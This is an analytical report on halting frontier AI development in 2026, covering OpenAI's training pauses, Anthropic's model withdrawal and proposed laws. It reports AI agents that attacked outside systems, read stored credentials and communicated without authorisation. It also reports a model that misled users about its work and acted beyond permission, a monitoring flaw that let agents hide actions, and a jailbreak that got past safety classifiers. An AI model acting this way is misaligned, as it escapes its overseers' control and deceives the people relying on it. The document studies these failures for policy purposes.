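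During the September pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released less than a month before. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the Wall Street Journal that the new version was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

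The decision blocked a release but did not stop training, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL and later versions of GPT-6. The regression also shows why one good set of test results cannot justify later runs. In August OpenAI had tested whether its models would attack the surrounding systems when given the hardest tasks from the July security test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra attempted none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, yet the next version was less honest and less careful about its limits.

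The table sets out the six stops.

| Stop | From event to decision | What stopped | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the attack, 20–25 July | Attack 11–13 July, alert 19 July, link to Hugging Face 20 July | The security test, then all work with the research model and its derivatives | Other research, as OpenAI cleared each workload | Case-by-case approval under stricter controls |
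| Two-week RL pause, July–August | Began after the attack; exact dates not public | RL on the latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| Astra work, from 7 August | Same day as the finding that Astra might be "Critical" | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Moving each workload to more secure systems |
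| Largest RL run, until 28 August | On hold by 18 August; start of the hold not public | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | New safety and security requirements |
| September pause, 20 September–1 October | Apparently the same day | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Attack tests on OpenAI's own defences | Repairs, better monitoring and better shutdown systems |
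| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | After internal tests | Public release | Plans for further RL on the same base model | No return announced for this version |

### Who decided, and who could check

OpenAI has said little about who made these decisions. Its posts of 18 August, 26 August and 1 September did not name anyone who had ordered a stop or approved a restart. During the July response, teams reported regularly to executives, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July. Afterwards the company promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were not fully clear.

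One new rule takes the decision away from executives. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the staff on call had seen real misconduct by agents and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to stop it, if the system had given the alert its highest priority. The rule also suits decisions made in a hurry, because resuming a wrongly paused run from a checkpoint is much easier than undoing a break-in.

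The decision to restart training matters as much as the decision to stop, and OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research independently reviewed the attack, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review left out the warnings of May and June and every later decision to stop or restart, so it could show how the agents behaved but not why OpenAI had let them continue.

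On 22 October, three weeks after frontier training resumed, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood disclosed several vulnerabilities from a separate pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

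### What OpenAI gave up

In September OpenAI presented the RL pause as proof that it would keep its commitment to slow or stop development it could not make safe. It spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside estimates that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million.

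The cost of the pause itself is harder to estimate. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would have cost about $67 million. But smaller-scale training and other research continued, so OpenAI probably found work for many of its chips. The lost time may have mattered more than the money. OpenAI later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers kept comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

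These stops are evidence against the view that no developer will stop unless its rivals do. OpenAI made none of them conditional on what Anthropic or Google did. It also gave up GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time commercially, when, in thezvi's judgement, Anthropic was ahead with Claude Opus 5.5.

But the attack had also made continuing the training much less attractive. In the second version of the two-developer game described earlier, a developer gains less from racing ahead alone if doing so risks disaster, and OpenAI had just seen what such a disaster might look like. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. OpenAI would have had to interrupt some work for repairs even if it had cared only about its own property. Commercial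 interest may also explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want a model that misleads them about its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed that decision to the normal course of business.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop training for a few weeks once the danger is plain. In May and June, when the evidence was weaker, it kept a test running even though stopping that one test would have disrupted its work very little. The failure to stop then is the more worrying precedent, because a developer may not have a visible but limited accident before a much worse one.

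### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, with the September pause still in force, OpenAI proposed a way to make such decisions earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

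The main claim in such a case might be that a run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. OpenAI's guidelines suggest that the developer support this by showing that training does not reward cheating, that containment would hold if the model misbehaved anyway, and that monitors would catch an escape in time. Staff and AI agents could check the training tasks for flaws that reward dishonest solutions. They could also attack the containment themselves, as OpenAI did in September, and test how much known misconduct the monitors detect.

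The three arguments are strongest if they fail independently. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of ten, containment fails in one attempt out of 20, and monitors miss one escape out of ten. An undetected escape would then happen in one run out of 2,000. But a model clever enough to defeat the containment may also be clever enough to deceive the monitors. If every model that escaped also deceived the monitors, the figure would be one in 200, and the safety case would have understated the risk tenfold. METR and Redwood found a flaw in the monitoring, so this concern is not just theoretical.

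*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, also describes who decides under the guidelines. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

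If this procedure had existed in May, it might have prevented the attack. The internet access that staff saw that month would have undermined any claim that containment worked, giving the company a reason to pause. The research model was in training at the time, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI could have paused training more than six weeks before the break-in.

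That depends on the news reaching whoever was responsible for the safety case, and in May it did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response. Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. This would not have helped in June, because staff responded on 27 June and then advised against stopping. The attack also took place during an evaluation, whereas the guidelines cover only RL training and not the later use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case for training might have led OpenAI to correct the model before the evaluation, but it would not have governed the evaluation.

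A safety case can also be wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated its containment before July, and would probably have cited those tests in a safety case. The dissenting report is the best protection against this, if its writer has the time and standing to resist a team that wants to start training. Even then, the leaders with a veto all work for a company that loses time when they use it. OpenAI tried to counter that pressure by making the leaders in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and by counting safety in their performance reviews.

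OpenAI resumed frontier RL three days after publishing the guidelines, while it was still putting them into practice. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This moves some decisions from after an incident to before one, because staff now have to justify continuing rather than stopping. But OpenAI still judges those justifications itself, and it wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

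## The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, its newest public model, worldwide. The department issued the order about a day after Amazon warned officials about the model. Anthropic disagreed with the government's decision, whereas in other cases Anthropic and OpenAI had decided for themselves to stop.

The order stopped deployment of a finished model but did not require Anthropic to stop any training. It is still the closest case of a state halting frontier AI in haste, because officials had only hours to judge disputed technical evidence and had no law written for the purpose. A government trying to stop a training run at short notice would probably face the same difficulties.

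### From warning to shutdown in a day

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. The classifiers were very important because the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

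On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned the administration that someone could jailbreak Fable 5, meaning get round its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy spoke by phone to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Within 24 hours, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to decide what to do.

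A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first contacted Amodei around noon on Friday and that he joined the discussions about an hour and a quarter later. In the meantime, the company offered other executives. Administration officials said they had been told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false".

At 1 pm, officials told Anthropic to take down both models because of a "national security threat", according to an Axios source cited by Demir (2026). They gave the company 90 minutes. Amodei then argued his case in three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He said the jailbreak was limited to one method and did not open up the model generally. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026).

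Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 pm, nine hours after the reported 1 pm demand.

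Restoring access to Fable 5 took much longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press reports that Lutnick's letter easing the controls also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

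The order may have slowed some research at Anthropic, because for two weeks its foreign employees could not legally use the company's best model. They could still use its other models, and nothing prevented the company from running its training clusters.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic's position replied that the administration had neither begged nor asked, and had only set a deadline without giving details of the threat. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises Trump, says Amodei called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic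 linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic's side says the company immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix the problem.

The reported times are consistent with parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter came, so officials probably kept talking after the deadline. But hours of talks would not have helped Anthropic much if nobody told it what to fix.

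The evidence is also in dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

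Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale, so its results need some caution. But most of the models it used for comparison were public, which makes the claim fairly easy to check. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic also says it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon had got through only to abilities within that margin and not to the dangerous ones, but officials could reasonably have worried that the next person would get further.

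It is less clear which technical agencies the administration consulted. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

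These statements can all be true, since an NSA opinion is not a formal review by several departments. They do not show that CAISI examined Amazon's findings before the letter went out. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both sets of safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting their view fairly, the government's own testers rated highly the safeguards whose supposed failure prompted the order.

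What happened before the release is also disputed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had completed testing with the government and received approval to deploy Fable. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if the official meant a request made before 9 June.

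The order also followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but without a written technical finding, outsiders could not tell how much the decision was based on the jailbreak rather than the dispute.

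### What time pressure does to decisions

Psychologists have found that urgency can distort a choice in several ways. First, people consider fewer options. In *Decision Making Under Stress*, Keinan (1987) gave 101 students decision problems on a computer and threatened some of them with a painful shock. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the alternatives, and they looked through them less systematically. Keinan set no time limit, so the threat alone produced the effect.

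People in a hurry also give more weight to negative information. In *The Harassed Decision Maker*, Wright (1974) asked students to judge cars from short descriptions. Those under time pressure used fewer of the facts and relied more on the unfavourable ones. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Choice Behavior*, Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between pairs of gambles. With 8 seconds, they chose the less risky gamble more often and spent more of their time looking at what they might lose.

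Time pressure has a less consistent effect on attitudes to risk. *Tempus Fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) found that it did not change people's willingness to gamble over gains but made them more cautious about losses. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, the effect depended on how the experimenters described the gamble.

This would suggest that rushed officials lean towards stopping if they see an attack as the loss to avoid. But Amodei was also in a hurry, and for him the obvious loss was having to withdraw a product he had launched three days earlier. Time pressure could therefore have made both sides less willing to compromise. It might also explain why the argument narrowed so quickly to whether to take the model down. Officials did reportedly ask Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, but there were other options, such as closer monitoring or limiting access to known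 customers.

These results apply only partly to senior officials. The students had seconds or minutes, small stakes and no advisers, whereas the administration had most of a day and could call the NSA. Group deliberation can also help, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But seniority itself seems to offer less protection than one might expect. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that scholars had overstated the differences between them. The comparison covered political decisions in general and did not test the effects of time pressure.

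Experience helps most when people have made many similar decisions and learned how they turned out, as fire commanders have. Nobody in the administration had ever ordered a frontier model offline, so nobody had learned from experience which warnings were serious. The laboratory evidence is therefore a reason to expect the same tendencies in officials, but it can't show how large they would be or whether they changed the outcome on 12 June.

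### When to stop first and investigate afterwards

Leaning towards bad news is sometimes right. If waiting could be disastrous and little would be lost by stopping, a leader should stop before the evidence is complete. Let p be the probability that harm occurs during the wait and that stopping would have prevented it, H the size of the harm, and C the loss from stopping for the same period. The leader should stop now if p × H is greater than C.

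Suppose investigators need a week to check a warning, and officials think there is a 2 per cent chance that attackers will use the model to do $50 billion of damage during that week. The expected harm is $1 billion. If taking the model offline for the week costs $0.3 billion, officials should do it, even though an attack is unlikely. At that cost, a shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.6 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published comparable ones for Fable.

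The rule counts only harm that the stop would prevent, so the dispute over other models is important. If attackers could do 80 per cent of the expected damage with models that remain on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent only $0.2 billion of it, less than the cost of the stop. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws was therefore an argument against the order even if the flaws were dangerous.

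The calculation supports a stop of one week but not an open-ended one. Suppose the 2 per cent comes from a 10 per cent chance that the jailbreak is serious and a 20 per cent chance that, if it is, attackers will exploit it within the week. By the end of the week, investigators know whether it is serious. If it is, the expected harm of putting the model back unrepaired is 20 per cent of $50 billion, or $10 billion a week, and officials should extend the order until someone has fixed the model. If the jailbreak is harmless, which is nine times as likely, each further week costs $0.3 billion and prevents no harm. At that rate, an 18-day stop would cost about $0.77 billion, of which $0.47 billion would come after the first week.

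Officials could lift an open-ended order as soon as the evidence cleared the model, but they have little incentive to hurry. People will blame them if an attack follows, while the harm from leaving the order in place falls on the developer and its customers. One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability. If an order expires, officials have to produce new evidence to continue it.

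Rasser (2026) proposes a procedure of this kind in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A new agency would review an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to get independent validation and publish a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would check one specific claim against tests it had done before the model's release. That deadline may be optimistic for CAISI, which now has roughly 30 staff, although it has completed more than 40 evaluations.

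An order with a deadline could lapse while the threat remained. Officials should be able to renew it, but each renewal should require a new finding. Otherwise, they could extend the order indefinitely without justifying it again.

Pausing a training run may cost much less. At the chip price assumed earlier for Astra, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a week costs about $34 million. Against a possible harm of $50 billion, the break-even probability is only about 0.07 per cent. This excludes the value of the lost lead, which could be far larger than the cost of the chips. Harm in any given week may also be less likely, because a model in training has no public users, although OpenAI's agents showed that a model can cause damage before its release.

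### What the law allows

The Commerce Department improvised with export controls, using an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send such a letter without public consultation, which explains how it could act in an afternoon.

The government's power to issue the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether a company exports a model by answering someone's prompts. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service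 outside these rules. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers. Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory is at least plausible and suggests that some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology.

Export controls could affect training only indirectly. Rozenshtein thinks the law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Controlling the weights would not affect users, but it would keep foreign employees away from the model. That could disrupt a training run by removing the people who manage it, and perhaps the people best able to make it safe. A developer with enough American staff could continue training.

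Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which sets up a voluntary process. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development has advanced enough cyber abilities to count as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials may therefore learn about a model during training if its developer chooses to tell them, but the order gives them no power to stop the run.

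The June episode put some pressure on companies to follow this voluntary system. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Within weeks OpenAI protested but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Perez. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and quicker reports of jailbreaks.

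Representative Ted Lieu introduced a more direct proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. The bill would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. Operators would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a loss of control.

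A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so it lacks the protection that the stop-now calculation requires. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators and make it possible to restart.

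The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because the secretary could act only after an incident had occurred and Amazon's researchers had only found a weakness. It is unclear whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would qualify as an incident, because the bill excludes events in structured testing and the attack began in a test. The bill does not mention training. An order to "shut down" a system might stop further training of a model already on sale, but it would not seem to cover a new model that no customer had used.

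The European Commission can require a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a firmer legal basis than the one Lutnick used, but it concerns a model's availability on the market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor.

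These gaps are typical of the forty instruments in Perez's survey. Only seven have binding provisions on stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Perez counts an instrument among the seven if it lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that it can be halted. Only three of the seven target a system in operation, and the others mainly concern services or the right to use a system. None targets model development. The provisions that do are voluntary, such as the frameworks in which Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to delay or halt development under certain conditions.

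California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a training run, the model itself and every derivative they controlled. They would also have had to state in advance when they would do so. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Amodei's later proposal to let regulators block training would go further by giving the decision to someone outside the company.

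Perez also coded 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and in 972 of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible but something it required was missing, and in 506 of the 632 that was legal authority. Two language models did most of the coding, and the result depends partly on a decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. In the few cases involving AI agents, the missing element was usually technical.

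The obstacle to halting a training run looks more like a lack of legal authority, since engineers already stop runs routinely. If a developer refused to cooperate, the government would have to act through whoever controls the chips, the servers or the electricity. Perez found no instrument in force that provides for stopping an AI system at any of those three points.

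## The developers' call to slow down and the answers from Washington and Beijing, September to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of several AI companies asked governments to help slow the technology their companies were building. They argued, as Anthropic had when it rewrote its policy in February, that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. The White House responded with a voluntary accord and a hotline to Beijing. As of early December, Congress had still not given anyone the power to stop a training run.

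### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause. Signing therefore committed them to nothing, which may be why employees of rival companies could agree on the text.

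On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capability now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

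He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models.
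2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, as the blogger Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Their agreement did not oblige any of them to slow down before the others did.

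Working with evaluators was the one step a company could take alone. Anthropic committed to this at once and had begun working with some evaluators by the end of November. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, welcomed the commitment from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. But his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also says that the evaluators do not get everything an employee would, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators can examine training, so they could make a pause easier to verify, but Amodei did not propose letting them order one.

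### Why rivals may need an antitrust exemption

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". Antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. American courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against the harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

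Even a court willing to weigh benefits and harms might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead allows that a court might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to expect years of litigation over a joint pause, and customers who won could recover three times their losses. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials chose not to.

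Making a joint pause binding would also increase the legal risk. A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement with its rivals, so OpenAI's stops and Anthropic's delay raise little legal concern. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties would be harder to break, but it would also give plaintiffs written proof of the agreement. Felstead thinks companies could more easily defend separate contracts with the same auditor, who would test their models and trigger pauses. Under those contracts, one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

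Felstead prefers a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could also create a safe harbour for safety work, like the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Federal agencies could at least promise in guidance to weigh the benefits of such agreements, but states could still sue.

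### Washington's answer

Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu's (2026) summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the president's terms were that the companies press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

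The Accord has four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and ensure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense" to put these steps into law as the technology develops.

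The Accord covers training only by asking companies to monitor it. It contains no trigger for stopping a run and no exit condition. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

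Signing beside the president and five competitors probably makes it more embarrassing for a company to abandon these controls. But a company could honour the whole Accord without slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology. He was praising the controls and audits, and did not mention pace in that comment.

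### Beijing's answer

China's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary hostile to Amodei, reports both reactions. It also notes that China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so Chinese officials may share some of Amodei's concern despite their hostile response.

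Beijing had a reason to be suspicious. Amodei wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety and keep its controls on chip exports. In November he backed three bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The policies fit together from an American point of view, because a China with fewer chips leaves American companies more room to slow down, but to Beijing they could look like an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

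Washington and Beijing reached a limited agreement in September. During a state visit, the White House announced that it was setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the move. Axios reported that month that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

The hotline at most commits each government to tell the other about an incident, and the dialogue commits them only to talk, so neither restricts training. The hotline could still be valuable in an emergency. If agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese company, a prompt explanation might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government.

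### Amodei's five principles for a law

In the 30 November essay that announced Anthropic's pretraining delay, Amodei also outlined regulation for Congress. In June, he had argued that the government should require tests of dangerous models and be able to block them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The new outline applies to companies at or near the frontier and would also let the government block training. The table draws on summaries of the outline in Hot Air and in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

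| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and before release. They disclose serious incidents. | A company has to examine the risks of a run, but this principle alone does not stop it. |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. | The government can block training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. |
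| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits assessors from the government or from licensed private organisations. | Assessors can check whether a company is obeying a stop. |
| Waiting period | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can extend the wait. | Training continues without the newest model's help. |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them. | The agency can block training of a model that passes a threshold without meeting the standards. |

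The principles on testing and pacing both let the government block training, but on different grounds. Under the testing principle, officials would have to find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, while under the pacing principle they would only have to find that it had passed a threshold without the required protection, even if nobody had shown an imminent danger. Much of the burden of proof would therefore fall on the developer. Amodei suggests that CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, could set the thresholds, but it would need to grow considerably.

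According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei also considered a cap on the compute that companies devote to improving capabilities, but preferred thresholds. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, prefers a cap. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its researcher Eli Lifland (2026) doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements about which models are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is too weak. A compute cap doesn't require that judgement, but it would slow safe and dangerous research alike, and it would restrain progress less as companies learned to get more from the same chips.

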